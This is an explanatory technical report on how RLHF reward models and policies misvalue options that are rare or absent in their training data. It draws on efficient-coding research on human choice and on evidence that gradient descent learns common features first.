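# How Reward Models and Policies Value Options Far from Their Training Data

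## Reward models, policies and what counts as far from the training data

A reward model is a neural network that gives a response a single number for its quality. A policy is the part of a system that chooses, using a rule that gives each action or response a probability in each situation. A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward that follows from an action in a situation. Engineers fit all three to a limited set of examples and then use them on options (anything the system can score or choose) that were rare in those examples or missing from them. The values of such options are often doubtful, sometimes in quite different ways.

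Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for tuning chatbots, combines the three parts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training loop. The policy, a language model, writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. A frozen copy of the policy, saved before tuning began, computes how probable the response was under the original policy. An optimiser then adjusts the policy to increase the score minus a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy. Some versions add a value function as another network.

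Reward models and value functions both put out numbers and are easy to confuse. Lambert separates them by what they predict and where their targets come from. A reward model judges a whole response and learns from stored human comparisons. A value function predicts the reward still to come from some point onwards, and its targets usually come from the current policy's own attempts, so they shift whenever the policy does. In games and robotics the common form is the Q-function, which takes an action a in a situation s:

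Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … given s and a ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a game gives one point for reaching a door three moves away, and γ is 0.9. The first move towards the door earns no immediate reward, but its value is 0.9² = 0.81 if the next two moves complete the path.

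### From a text to a score

A language model turns the text so far into a long vector of numbers, its hidden state, and a last layer turns that vector into probabilities for the next word. To build a reward model, engineers remove the last layer and fit a linear map with a single output in its place, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sets out. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the result as an inner product:

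r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

The vector h(x, y) is the hidden state for prompt x followed by response y, and the reward head u has one weight for each entry of h. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg. Response A gives a time for a soft yolk and has h = (2, 1, −1). Response B is "until it is done" and has h = (1, 0.5, −1). With u = (0.5, 1, 0.5), A scores 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and B scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

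The weights come from comparisons, because a person can often say which of two answers is better without being able to put a grade on either. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model for such data, turns two scores into the probability that a judge picks A over B:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which for one pair is −ln σ(gap), where the gap is r(chosen) − r(rejected). The model scores egg answer A 1 point higher than B, so it gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. The size of the correction is 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.27 if the judge chose A and 0.73 if the judge chose B. When the chosen answer scores 4 points higher, the correction is only 0.02, so pairs that the model already separates well have almost no further influence.

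Add 100 to both scores and nothing happens. The gap is still 1, and so the probability, the loss and the correction stay as they were. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the general statement: one can add any constant c(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x, a different constant for each prompt if one likes, without changing a single predicted preference. Only differences between responses to the same prompt carry meaning. A score of 1.5 for an egg answer and 0.2 for an answer about tax law do not show that the egg answer is better. (Stretching the scores is another matter. Doubling both egg scores makes the gap 2 and raises the probability to 0.88.)

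Correcting the scores of one pair also changes the scores of other responses. If the hidden states stay fixed, a training step changes u in the direction h(A) − h(B), here (1, 0.5, 0). The third entry is zero because A and B have the same third entry in their hidden states. If this is true of the two responses in every training pair, training never changes the third weight, which keeps its random initial value. Here that value is 0.5, so a strange response with h = (0, 0, 4) scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, above both egg answers. If the weight had started at −0.5, the strange response would have scored −2, and A would still have beaten B by exactly 1. In practice training also changes the hidden states, so the third weight is never this isolated from training, but the example shows how a reward model can fit all its comparisons and still give arbitrary scores to other responses.

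The Bradley-Terry model is a simplification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, only the difference between two rewards matters, and judgements of different pairs are independent. Real judges often break these assumptions. If a group of people prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. Below, "true value" therefore means the value by the standard that the builders wanted the model to learn, even if that standard is flawed. "Misvaluation" means any gap between the true value and the model's value.

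### From scores to a policy

The learned score is a proxy reward: the optimiser raises it in place of the true value. The charge for moving away from the frozen copy keeps this from going too far. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a tuned policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

summed over all responses y. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that π₀ made improbable. Tuning then maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the price of drift. Zhao derives the best policy in a few lines. For a single prompt, set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one:

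r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − β + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. Hence

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With a very large β the policy stays at π₀. As β approaches zero it piles up on the highest-scoring response. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the same formula with β multiplying the reward, so a large β means strong tuning in their notation and weak tuning in Zhao's. Actual training only approximates this optimum, since nobody can enumerate all responses.

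The formula shows that a policy's probabilities are not its values. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies and β = 1. "Hello" has a base probability of 0.60 and "Good day" one of 0.06, and both have reward 1. A curt "What?" has a base probability of 0.34 and reward 0. After tuning, the probabilities are 0.76, 0.08 and 0.16. "Hello" is still ten times as probable as "Good day", although their rewards are equal, and the rude reply is twice as probable as "Good day", although its reward is lower. To be as probable as "Hello", "Good day" would need an extra reward of ln 10, about 2.3, just to offset its lower base probability.

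A policy may seldom pick an unusual option because it assigns the option a low value, or because the base model it was trained from seldom produced that option. To tell which, one has to divide the policy's probabilities by the base model's. Researchers also use this division to calculate a reward from a language model's own probabilities.

### Rare, newly combined, unfamiliar

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Inputs from outside the training distribution are called out-of-distribution. These terms are too broad, because almost any response longer than a sentence appears in no training set, and most such responses pose no difficulty. Whether a response poses difficulty depends on how its features relate to those in the training data.

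A rare option appears in only a small share of the training data. Among a hundred thousand comparisons, for example, a dozen might involve an answer in verse. *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (2022) treats rarity within one domain separately from a change of domain, and counts a sentence as rare if a language model assigns it a low probability. The data constrain the value of a rare option only loosely, and getting that value right does little to reduce the average loss that the model is trained to minimise.

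A new combination joins parts that each occur in the data, but never together. An example is tax advice in verse, for a model trained on tax advice only in prose and on verse only about the sea. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) defines this precisely, using pictures of two simple shapes as its running example. The training data have "compositional support" for the test data if each shape, considered separately, appears in the same variants in both, even if the training pictures leave out some pairings. Whether a model can then value a new pairing depends on how the parts interact. Knowing the value of each part is enough if the values simply add up, but not if a rhyme that charms in a poem about the sea is irritating in a letter about overdue payments.

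An option is unfamiliar if it is unlike anything in the training data or needs knowledge that the model lacks. An answer in a script that no training text used is unfamiliar in the first way, and a question in everyday English about a person whom no training text mentions is unfamiliar in the second. Zhao gives a short proof that when the data leave out an option's features entirely, data alone cannot determine its value. Two rules for the true value can agree on everything the training distribution covers and be opposite in some region it never reaches. Both rules generate identical training data, so any learning method returns the same model for both, and that model is wrong in the region for at least one of them. The value the model assigns there comes from its architecture, its starting weights or its earlier training.

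The same option can fall under different headings for different models. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, use two operations on letters. One replaces every letter with the one thirteen places further on, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. A request to move the first letter twice is a new combination for a model trained on the other three ways of chaining two operations, but wholly unfamiliar to a model trained only on replacing letters twice. Their scheme also has a grade in between, where one part of a task is known and another is not. This report counts such tasks as unfamiliar, because the training data contain nothing about the unknown part. An option can also be both rare and new. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) studies test items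 that combine several features, each of which may have occurred only once in training.

Reward models are trained in two stages. The hidden state comes largely from a vast body of ordinary text, and the reward head from a much smaller set of comparisons. Poems about taxes, for example, may be common in the text but absent from the comparisons. Anyone who describes a response as "far from the training data" therefore needs to specify which data they mean.

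### Biased, coarse, unreliable

The table below is an invented example. It shows eight responses to one prompt, scored by a reward model trained three times with different random seeds. Only A and B resemble the training data. Each run could add its own constant to every score, so the scores in each run are shifted to make A and B average 2, which is the average of their true values.

| Response | True value | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean of runs |
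|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | 3 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B (familiar) | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 3 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| D | 1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| E | 3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| F | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| G | 3 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| H | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

C and D are biased on average, because each scores about 1.5 too high in every run. C still beats D by roughly the right amount, so a test that compared only those two would show little error. The error appears when D is compared with B. The two are worth the same, but the mean scores give D an 82% chance of winning. If all eight scores had been 1.5 too high, there would have been no error, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the differences between them.

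The model scores E and F coarsely, giving them nearly the same score although their values differ. E's score is 1 too low and F's is 1 too high, so the errors cancel in the average over the pair. With a linear reward head, two responses must receive nearly the same score when their hidden states nearly coincide, because the gap in score is u · (h(E) − h(F)), which is at most the length of u times the distance between the two vectors. Further training runs that arrive at similar hidden states will also give E and F nearly the same score.

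The scores for G and H are unreliable. G leads by 5.5 in run 1, but H leads by 2 in run 2. The scores average out to the true values over many runs, but a deployed model uses a single run unless someone has built an average. A score that is too high by chance, like G's 5.0, does the most damage when a later step picks the option with the highest score.

For a single response, the expected squared error over runs is the square of the mean error plus the variance between runs. Nearly all of it is squared mean error for C, and all of it is variance for G (3.5 on the three runs shown). Coarseness is a pattern across responses, in which mean errors move the estimates for good and bad options towards a common value, so it has no separate term in this sum.

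Accuracy, the usual measure of reward models, obscures these distinctions. Razin and colleagues define it as the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response outscores the rejected one, with a tie counting as half. A model that gives every response the same score gets 0.5, and a model that scores at random also averages 0.5. Accuracy on C and D is perfect. Telling the failures apart requires familiar options for comparison, unfamiliar options that differ in true value, and more than one training run, and few studies include all three.

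Three questions therefore apply to any system that values options, whether it is a person choosing between sums of money or a network scoring text:

1. Is the value of an unfamiliar option wrong on average, and in which direction?
2. Is it represented too coarsely to tell a better unfamiliar option from a worse one?
3. Does it vary arbitrarily, so that another seed or another sample of data would have given a substantially different answer?

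## People choosing between sums of money, and value under a limited code

Efficient coding is a theory of how a brain with limited precision should divide that precision among the things it represents. *Bayesian efficient coding* describes the original version, in which Attneave and Barlow proposed that sensory neurons transmit as much information about their inputs as they can. Economists have since applied the idea to money, which is a good test case because everyone agrees that $21 is worth more than $20 and an experimenter can control how often each sum appears.

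An encoder here is anything that turns an amount into an internal signal. It has a capacity limit if there is a fixed bound on how much information the signal can carry, however the encoder is trained. The usual measure is mutual information, the average drop in uncertainty about the amount once the signal is known.

### How a limited code divides its precision

Suppose an amount x produces a signal μ(x) plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The Fisher information J(x) measures how fast the distribution of signals changes as x changes. In this case

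J(x) = ( μ′(x) / σ )²

and 1/√J(x) is roughly the smallest difference in x that the signal reliably reveals. The internal scale has a finite length, since a neuron can fire only so fast. Adding up √J(x) over all amounts gives the length of the scale divided by σ, so the limit takes the form

∫ √J(x) dx ≤ B

for some budget B. When the noise is weak, the mutual information equals the integral of p(x) ln √J(x) plus a constant, where p(x) is the density of amounts (how common they are near x). To maximise it within the budget, set the derivative with respect to √J(x) to zero, with a multiplier λ for the budget:

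p(x) / √J(x) − λ = 0, and so √J(x) = B × p(x)

In the last step, 1/λ equals B because p integrates to one. The square root of the Fisher information is therefore proportional to how common an amount is, and the smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to how common the amount is. As *Transformations of sensory information in the brain suggest changing criteria for optimality* points out, the result requires Fisher information to approximate mutual information well, and the approximation is best when the noise is weak and Gaussian.

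Suppose amounts range from $10 to $30, with a density of 0.09 per dollar below $20 and 0.01 above it, so that nine in ten are below $20. Spreading a budget of B = 200 evenly over this range gives a threshold of 10 cents everywhere. The best code has √J = 18 below $20 and √J = 2 above it, which gives thresholds of about 6 cents and 50 cents. The threshold is therefore one ninth as large where the density is nine times as high. The lower amounts also take up nine tenths of the code's internal scale, because the best μ(x) is proportional to the share of amounts below x.

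The ratio depends on the goal. *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* gives the general solution, in which the Fisher information J is the density raised to a power that depends on both the goal and the form of the limit. If the goal is to minimise the average squared error under the same budget, √J is proportional to the cube root of the density, and the ninefold difference in density makes the threshold for the rarer amounts only 2.1 times as high.

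Options usually have several features, and a limited code then has to divide its bits among them. Information theory solves this problem for independent Gaussian features by a procedure called reverse water-filling. Spending R bits on a feature with variance v reduces its squared error from v to v × 2^(−2R), so each further bit removes three quarters of whatever error remains. The next fraction of a bit therefore does most good on the feature with the largest remaining error. Following this rule brings the errors down to a common "water level" D, and any feature whose variance was below D from the start gets nothing. With variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and a water level of 0.05:

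| Variance | Bits: ½ log₂(variance / D), or 0 | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Two options that differ only in the third feature produce the same code, so they can't be distinguished at any later stage. The third feature gets bits only when the total budget exceeds about 5 bits, and the budget here is 2.66. A feature that is absent from most examples has low variance, so it can easily get no bits even if it matters a great deal when it occurs. The remedy is to change the goal so that errors in such a feature count for more. If a squared error in the third feature counts a hundred times as much as the same squared error in the others, the calculation treats the feature's variance as 1 and gives it 2.16 bits.

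### Narrow and wide ranges of prizes

*Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (Frydman and Jin, 2020) tested the theory on 150 students at the University of Southern California. Each student made 600 choices between a certain payment and a lottery with an even chance of a prize or nothing. In the narrow condition, the prize ranged from $16 to $24 and the certain payment from $8 to $12. In the wide condition, the ranges were $8 to $32 and $4 to $16, with the same averages. Each student made 300 choices in each condition, with the conditions in random order. Thirty choices were identical in both conditions, which allowed a comparison on the same amounts.

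Frydman and Jin's encoder comes from *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* (Heng, Woodford and Polania, 2020). It consists of n units, each of which gives a high or a low reading, and the signal is the number of high readings. When n is large, the most informative rule makes the probability of a high reading sin²(πF(x)/2), where F(x) is the share of amounts below x. The Fisher information of this code is nπ²p(x)², the same result as before with a budget of π√n. They fitted n to each student's choices and found an average of 8.5, with large differences between students. With n = 8.5, the formula gives noise of about $0.87 on a prize in the narrow condition and $2.62 in the wide one, though the formula is only rough when n is this small.

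The students did respond more sharply in the narrow condition. On the shared choices, an extra dollar of certain payment raised the probability of taking it by 18.6 percentage points in the narrow condition and 13.7 in the wide one. They also decided faster, in 1.97 seconds against 2.20. Practice with the amounts does not explain the difference, because students who started with the narrow range became less sensitive when they met the same thirty choices again within the wide range. (For students who went the other way, the change was weaker and only partly significant.)

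In a simpler task without the lottery, students saw a number and said whether it was above or below 65. On numbers from 56 to 74, they were right 95.0% of the time when all the numbers came from that range and 92.3% when the numbers ran from 31 to 99. The students already knew all these numbers, so the only change was how often they had seen them in the last few minutes.

Both tasks vary the width of an even distribution, which makes every amount more or less common at once, so they provide little evidence about how common and rare amounts differ within a single distribution. Frydman and Jin's second experiment tests this more directly, because it kept the range fixed and changed which prizes were common. According to the published version, *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (2022), people perceived the upside of a lottery more accurately and took more risk when large prizes were common.

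Hertel, Igan and Smith (2023), in *On the dynamics of the responses in Frydman and Jin (2022)*, reanalysed the data from both experiments and disagree with the paper's conclusions. They reproduced the main result of the first experiment, but the difference between conditions was no longer statistically significant once they included the amounts from the previous trial. They also found no sign that the difference grew over the session, as it should have if students were gradually learning the distribution. They think people simply react to what they have just seen. In the second experiment, they found that people were less sensitive to the amounts they saw more often, which is the opposite of the prediction.

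The objection to the second experiment is the more damaging one, because the theory's central claim fails there if sensitivity within a fixed range falls as amounts become more common. The other findings are weaker evidence against the theory, since an effect can lose significance without being zero, and a lack of growth after the first thirty trials could also mean that people adapt quickly.

### A budget that grows with the range

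With a fixed budget, noise should grow in proportion to the range. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026), in *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, found that it grows more slowly. They asked 36 people to estimate the number of dots in a cloud shown for half a second, with the number drawn uniformly from 50 to 70, 40 to 80 or 30 to 90. For clouds of exactly 60 dots, the standard deviation of the estimates was 4.2 with the narrowest range, 6.8 with the middle one and 8.4 with the widest. A fixed-budget model that allows for imprecise use of the response slider, fitted to the two narrower ranges, predicts 9.7 for the widest. The data match noise that grows with the square root of the range.

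In a second task, people saw five red and five blue numbers and chose the colour with the higher average. The noise grew in proportion to the range raised to the power ¾. When Prat-Carrabin and Woodford reanalysed the lottery choices of Frydman and Jin, ¾ again fit best, clearly better than a power of 1 (a fixed budget) or 0 (no effect of range). The lottery ranges differ by a factor of three, so a power of ¾ means the noise grows by a factor of about 2.3.

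Both powers follow if people can buy more precision when they need it. Suppose a person collects n separate signals at a cost of λ each, and a fixed bound K applies to every signal. For amounts spread evenly over a range of width w, each signal has a Fisher information of K/w², and n signals leave a squared error of about w²/(nK). The person should choose n to minimise

w²/(nK) + λn

which gives n = w/√(λK). The noise, w/√(nK), then grows as √w. In a comparison task, errors come mainly from pairs of numbers that lie close together, and such pairs become less frequent in proportion as the range widens. The first term becomes w/(nK), the best n grows only as √w, and the noise grows as w to the power ¾.

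This is good evidence against a strictly fixed budget, though it rests on three widths in one task and two in each of the others. The tasks also differed in more than their goal, since one used dots and the other numerals. In the model, rare amounts still get the coarsest code, and the optimal Fisher information for an amount outside the range is zero.

Learning which amounts are common also takes mental effort. Heng and colleagues compared models on a task in which people judged which of two displays contained more items. In the best model, people adapt to the distribution while limiting how much they learn about it to save effort. This matters for any prediction about rare options, because a person who remembers only a few examples from the distribution will know little about its tail.

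### Foods, and noise that people fail to notice

A food has no printed value, so experimenters infer it from ratings. Brus, Aebersold and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, had 33 people rate the same foods twice, without warning them about the second round, and then choose between pairs. The more a person's ratings of the two foods varied between rounds, the less consistently that person chose the higher-rated one, which replicated an earlier result. This variation had no reliable effect on people's confidence in their choices, so unreliable values could not be detected from their confidence.

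In the earlier experiments, groups of 38 and 37 people rated about sixty supermarket foods and then chose between them. An efficient-coding model fitted to the ratings predicted the choices better than the alternatives did. The model uses each person's ratings to infer how common different values are in that person's experience. Because most participants liked most of the foods, it predicts more consistent choices among liked foods than among disliked ones. This is the opposite of Weber's law, under which larger magnitudes are harder to tell apart.

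The noise in these experiments is drawn anew for each rating, so averaging several ratings reduces it. Running a trained reward model again on the same input normally does not help, because its arbitrary errors change only with retraining.

### Towards common values or away from them

Given a noisy signal of an amount, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is the average of the possible amounts, weighted by how probable each is given the signal. If the noise is the same for every amount, this pulls estimates towards common values. For example, if amounts are normally distributed around $10 with a variance of 4, and the noise also has a variance of 4, a signal of $14 leads to an estimate of $12.

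Under an efficient code, the noise is larger for rare amounts. *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence* describes how this often makes the range of amounts compatible with a signal stretch further on the rare side, which can push the estimate away from common values. *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics* derives a bias proportional to the gradient of squared discriminability, so the bias vanishes where discrimination is best. The food experiments also found a push away from the most common values.

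Frydman and Jin's model, however, produces the opposite result. When small prizes are rare, its estimates of them are too high, shifted toward the common large prizes. A single code can produce both results. For example, with amounts from $10 to $30 again, the signal could be an amount's rank (the share of amounts below it) plus an error of +0.05 or −0.05, each equally likely.

- An amount of $20 has rank 0.90. The signal 0.85 could come from $18.89 or $20, which gives an estimate of $19.44. The signal 0.95 could come from $20 or $30, which gives $25. The average estimate is $22.22, too high by about $2.
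- An amount of $29 has rank 0.99. The signal 0.94 could come from $19.89 or $29, which gives $24.44. The signal 1.04 can only come from $29. The average estimate is $26.72, too low by about $2.

The first amount is at the boundary between common and rare values, where the lopsided noise pushes its estimate outwards. The second is near the top of the range, where no higher values balance the common ones below. So efficient coding alone doesn't determine whether a person overvalues or undervalues a rare option. That also depends on the amount of noise, the shape of the distribution and how close the option is to the edge. The prediction that people value rare options coarsely holds up better. Frydman and Jin have since proposed a similar account of how people distort probabilities, in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting* (2023).

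### A limit on actions instead of values

A system may represent every value perfectly and still neglect rare options, if the limit falls on the step from situation to action. Lai and Gershman call this policy compression. Their policy earns as much reward as it can while the mutual information between situation and action stays below a fixed bound. In other words, only so much of what the system knows about its situation can influence what it does. The best such policy is

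π(a | s) = P(a) × exp( βQ(s, a) ) / Z(s)

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, β rises as the bound loosens, and P(a) is how often the policy takes action a across all situations. The formula resembles the KL-regularised policy of the previous section, with P(a) in place of the frozen base policy. The difference is that P(a) depends on the policy itself. An action that the policy seldom takes has a low P(a), which makes the policy take it even less.

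Suppose action A earns 1 point in a common situation, which arises 90% of the time, and action B earns 1 point in a rare one. The wrong action earns nothing. With exp(β) = 8 and a frozen base policy that picks B 10% of the time, the tuned policy picks B in the rare situation with probability 0.47. Under policy compression with the same β, the policy never picks B, because each round of adjustment to the base policy lowers P(B) until it reaches zero. It picks B only when exp(β) exceeds 9. At exp(β) = 19, it picks the wrong action in 0.3% of common situations and 47% of rare ones.

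Q gives B its full point in the rare situation throughout, so here too the policy's probabilities are a poor guide to its values.

### Other explanations of the same choices

The contrast between narrow and wide ranges cannot by itself establish efficient coding. Frydman and Jin acknowledge that a broad class of theories predicts this contrast, including decision by sampling (in which people compare an amount with a few others from memory) and several forms of normalisation.

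Divisive normalisation is a computation that neuroscientists have observed in many brain areas. Each neuron's response is its input divided by a term that grows with the activity of its neighbours. Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie (2018), in *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*, use a version in which the response to option i settles at

Rᵢ = Vᵢ / (1 + G)

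where Vᵢ is the option's value and G is a weighted sum of all the responses. With weights of 1 and two options worth 12 and 8, G is 4 and the responses are 2.4 and 1.6. Add a third option worth 22, and G rises to 6. The first two responses fall to 1.71 and 1.14, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.80 to 0.57 although neither option has changed. If the noise stays the same, they become harder to tell apart.

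Zimmermann and colleagues added a slower circuit that carries the effect of past rewards into later trials. They tested the model against the choices of two monkeys picking between juices. The same test choices appeared in blocks with more variable rewards and blocks with less variable rewards. Both monkeys were more sensitive to differences in value in the less variable blocks, and the model reproduced this without explicitly representing the distribution of rewards. The model is a serious competitor because it needs neither an optimal code nor a learned prior. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford's results rule out only the simplest normalisation, which rescales every amount by the width of the range and therefore predicts noise proportional to that width.

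Another account explains changes in risk-taking by the weight given to gains and losses rather than by precision. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning and choice* (Jaskir and Frank, 2023) models two pathways in the brain, one that learns the benefits of an action and one that learns its costs. Dopamine rises when rewards have been plentiful and gives the benefits more weight. The model therefore predicts more gambling on the same offer in a richer context. Frydman and Jin also saw more gambling when large prizes were frequent. Because a change in weights can produce this pattern, it is weak evidence about the precision of a code.

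The better test of a capacity limit is whether making an encoder more precise about rare options makes it less precise about common ones. This must happen if the encoder has no spare capacity. Gradient descent can favour common features even in a network with spare capacity, but that network need not show this trade-off.

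## Why networks trained by gradient descent represent common features more finely

Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly changing every weight a little, in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. The method includes neither noise nor a limit on bits, yet it often produces networks that respond more sharply to common features than to rare ones. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, demonstrated this in networks that recognise objects in photographs and explained it with an equation for how fast weights grow. Their result concerns perception (the angles and colours in an image), so applying it to a system that scores options requires a further inference.

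### Angles and hues

They examined three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: VGG16 and ResNet18, which are convolutional networks, and a vision transformer. Each network received striped patches at different angles. The sensitivity of a layer is the squared change in its response for a small turn of the stripes, summed over its units:

D(θ) = Σ (∂yᵢ/∂θ)²

Here θ is the angle and yᵢ is the activation of unit i. If every unit had Gaussian noise with variance 1, D would equal the Fisher information from the previous section, which allows a comparison with human thresholds. The networks have no such noise, so D measures how far apart their responses to two angles are, not how often they confuse the two.

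All three networks were most sensitive to small tilts near horizontal and vertical, as people are. These are the most common angles in photographs. The pattern grew stronger in deeper layers. Networks with random weights did not show it, and shuffling the weights after training removed it.

To check whether the training images made networks more sensitive to horizontals and verticals than to diagonals, Benjamin and colleagues retrained networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees. Sensitivity to diagonals rose and sensitivity to horizontals and verticals fell, but part of the original preference remained. They traced this part to the architecture of some networks, which pool information over overlapping patches on a rectangular grid and so favour the grid's directions. The grid should not affect sensitivity to hue, and the results for hue were clearer. ResNet18 was most sensitive to the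 hues that are common in ImageNet, and when they retrained it on images with every hue shifted by 90 degrees, its sensitivity shifted to match. Each of these results comes from a single trained network, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

A capacity limit is an unlikely explanation. The networks have no noise when in use, their inner layers have more units than the image has pixels, and networks of this kind can memorise millions of examples of random noise.

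Networks might still become more sensitive to common features simply because those features do more to reduce the loss. In a smaller experiment, Benjamin and colleagues separated frequency from this effect. They trained a three-layer network to sort striped images into 60 bins by angle, with the most common angle three times as frequent as the rarest. They then randomly deleted more of the labels for common angles, until the data held the same total information about every angle's label. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles. But frequency alone was not enough, since the network did not learn features that carried no information about the labels.

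### How the weights grow

The explanation uses linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives exact solutions for how these networks change during training. The review *Neural networks* (2023) notes that nonlinear networks show many of the same patterns.

Suppose a network with a single matrix W has to reproduce its input x, so its output is Wx. The perfect solution is the identity matrix, which copies every feature equally well. If the network copies some features better than others, the difference must therefore come from training.

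The inputs split into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions. Call the variance of component i λᵢ. The matrix splits in a similar way, by singular value decomposition:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term of the singular value decomposition projects the input onto a direction vᵢ, scales the result by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs it along uᵢ. When training starts from small weights, the directions vᵢ rotate until they align with the principal components. After that, a change of 1 in component i changes the output by σᵢ, so the sensitivity to that component, measured as the squared change in output, is σᵢ².

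Half the average squared error along component i is λᵢ(1 − σᵢ)²/2. Gradient descent moves σᵢ down the slope of this error:

dσᵢ/dt = λᵢ(1 − σᵢ), and so σᵢ(t) = 1 − exp(−λᵢt)

if the weights start at zero. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Take the variances 1, 0.1 and 0.01, as in the example of reverse water-filling. At time 10, the network has learned fractions of about 1.00, 0.63 and 0.10 of the three components. At time 1000, all three are close to 1.

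Depth changes the speed. For a network of N matrices, Benjamin and colleagues give

dσᵢ/dt = N λᵢ σᵢ^(2(N−1)/N) (1 − σᵢ)

The middle factor disappears with one matrix, but with two, growth is also proportional to σᵢ, so a component stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Two-layer weights that all start at exactly zero never change, so the two-layer column below starts from 0.001.

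| Variance | One layer, time 10 | Two layers, time 10 | Either network, time 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.007 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

The equation is exact only if the singular vectors are aligned with the components from the start, but it is approximately right for small starting weights. Benjamin and colleagues divided the usual starting weights by 100. With large starting weights, a network can enter a "lazy" regime in which its inner features hardly change. It still learns some patterns before others, but the order depends on how similarly the untrained network represents the examples. The paper calls λ a standard deviation, but by its own definition λ is the variance, so a component with a tenth of the standard deviation takes a hundred times as long to learn.

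"Common" here loosely means "high in variance". A feature that is present in a share p of the examples and absent from the rest has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 for a feature in half the examples and about 0.01 for a feature in either 1% or 99% of them.

When the network has to predict a separate target, the one-layer equation becomes

dσᵢ/dt = cᵢ − λᵢσᵢ

where cᵢ is the covariance of the component with the target. The weight ends at cᵢ/λᵢ. If one unit of the feature always adds b to the target, then cᵢ = bλᵢ, and the weight approaches b at a rate set by the variance, as before. If two features have equal covariance instead, both weights start growing at the same speed, and the rarer feature ends with the larger one. Benjamin and colleagues accordingly expect greater sensitivity to common features only where a larger difference in usefulness does not outweigh the difference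 in frequency.

### Frequency in language models

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models (163 million parameters) to pick the larger of two countries. At each stage of training, they predicted the models' choices from the countries' areas, their order in the question, and how often each had appeared in training so far. The models first chose the country they had seen more often, then chose by position, and finally by area.

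In natural text, a few names are very common and most are rare. China appears 441 million times in the training data of OLMo-2, an openly documented family of language models, and Luxembourg appears 6.8 million times. When Chan and colleagues resampled their natural text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. When they balanced the practice questions too, the phase nearly vanished and the correct method appeared earliest. This is causal evidence for the role of frequency, although resampling also changes what the texts are about. Even late in training, models trained on the ordinary distribution were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country.

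Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, come closer to the worked example because they studied how models represent words, rather than which familiar names they choose. They tracked the vectors that two models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, assign to the thousand most common words, which they grouped by frequency. The vectors for the hundred most common words settled first. This was also the only group to lose all resemblance to its random starting vectors, while most of the other groups still had some at the end of training. The vectors for rarer words lagged because those words occurred less often, even though each occurrence moved them further.

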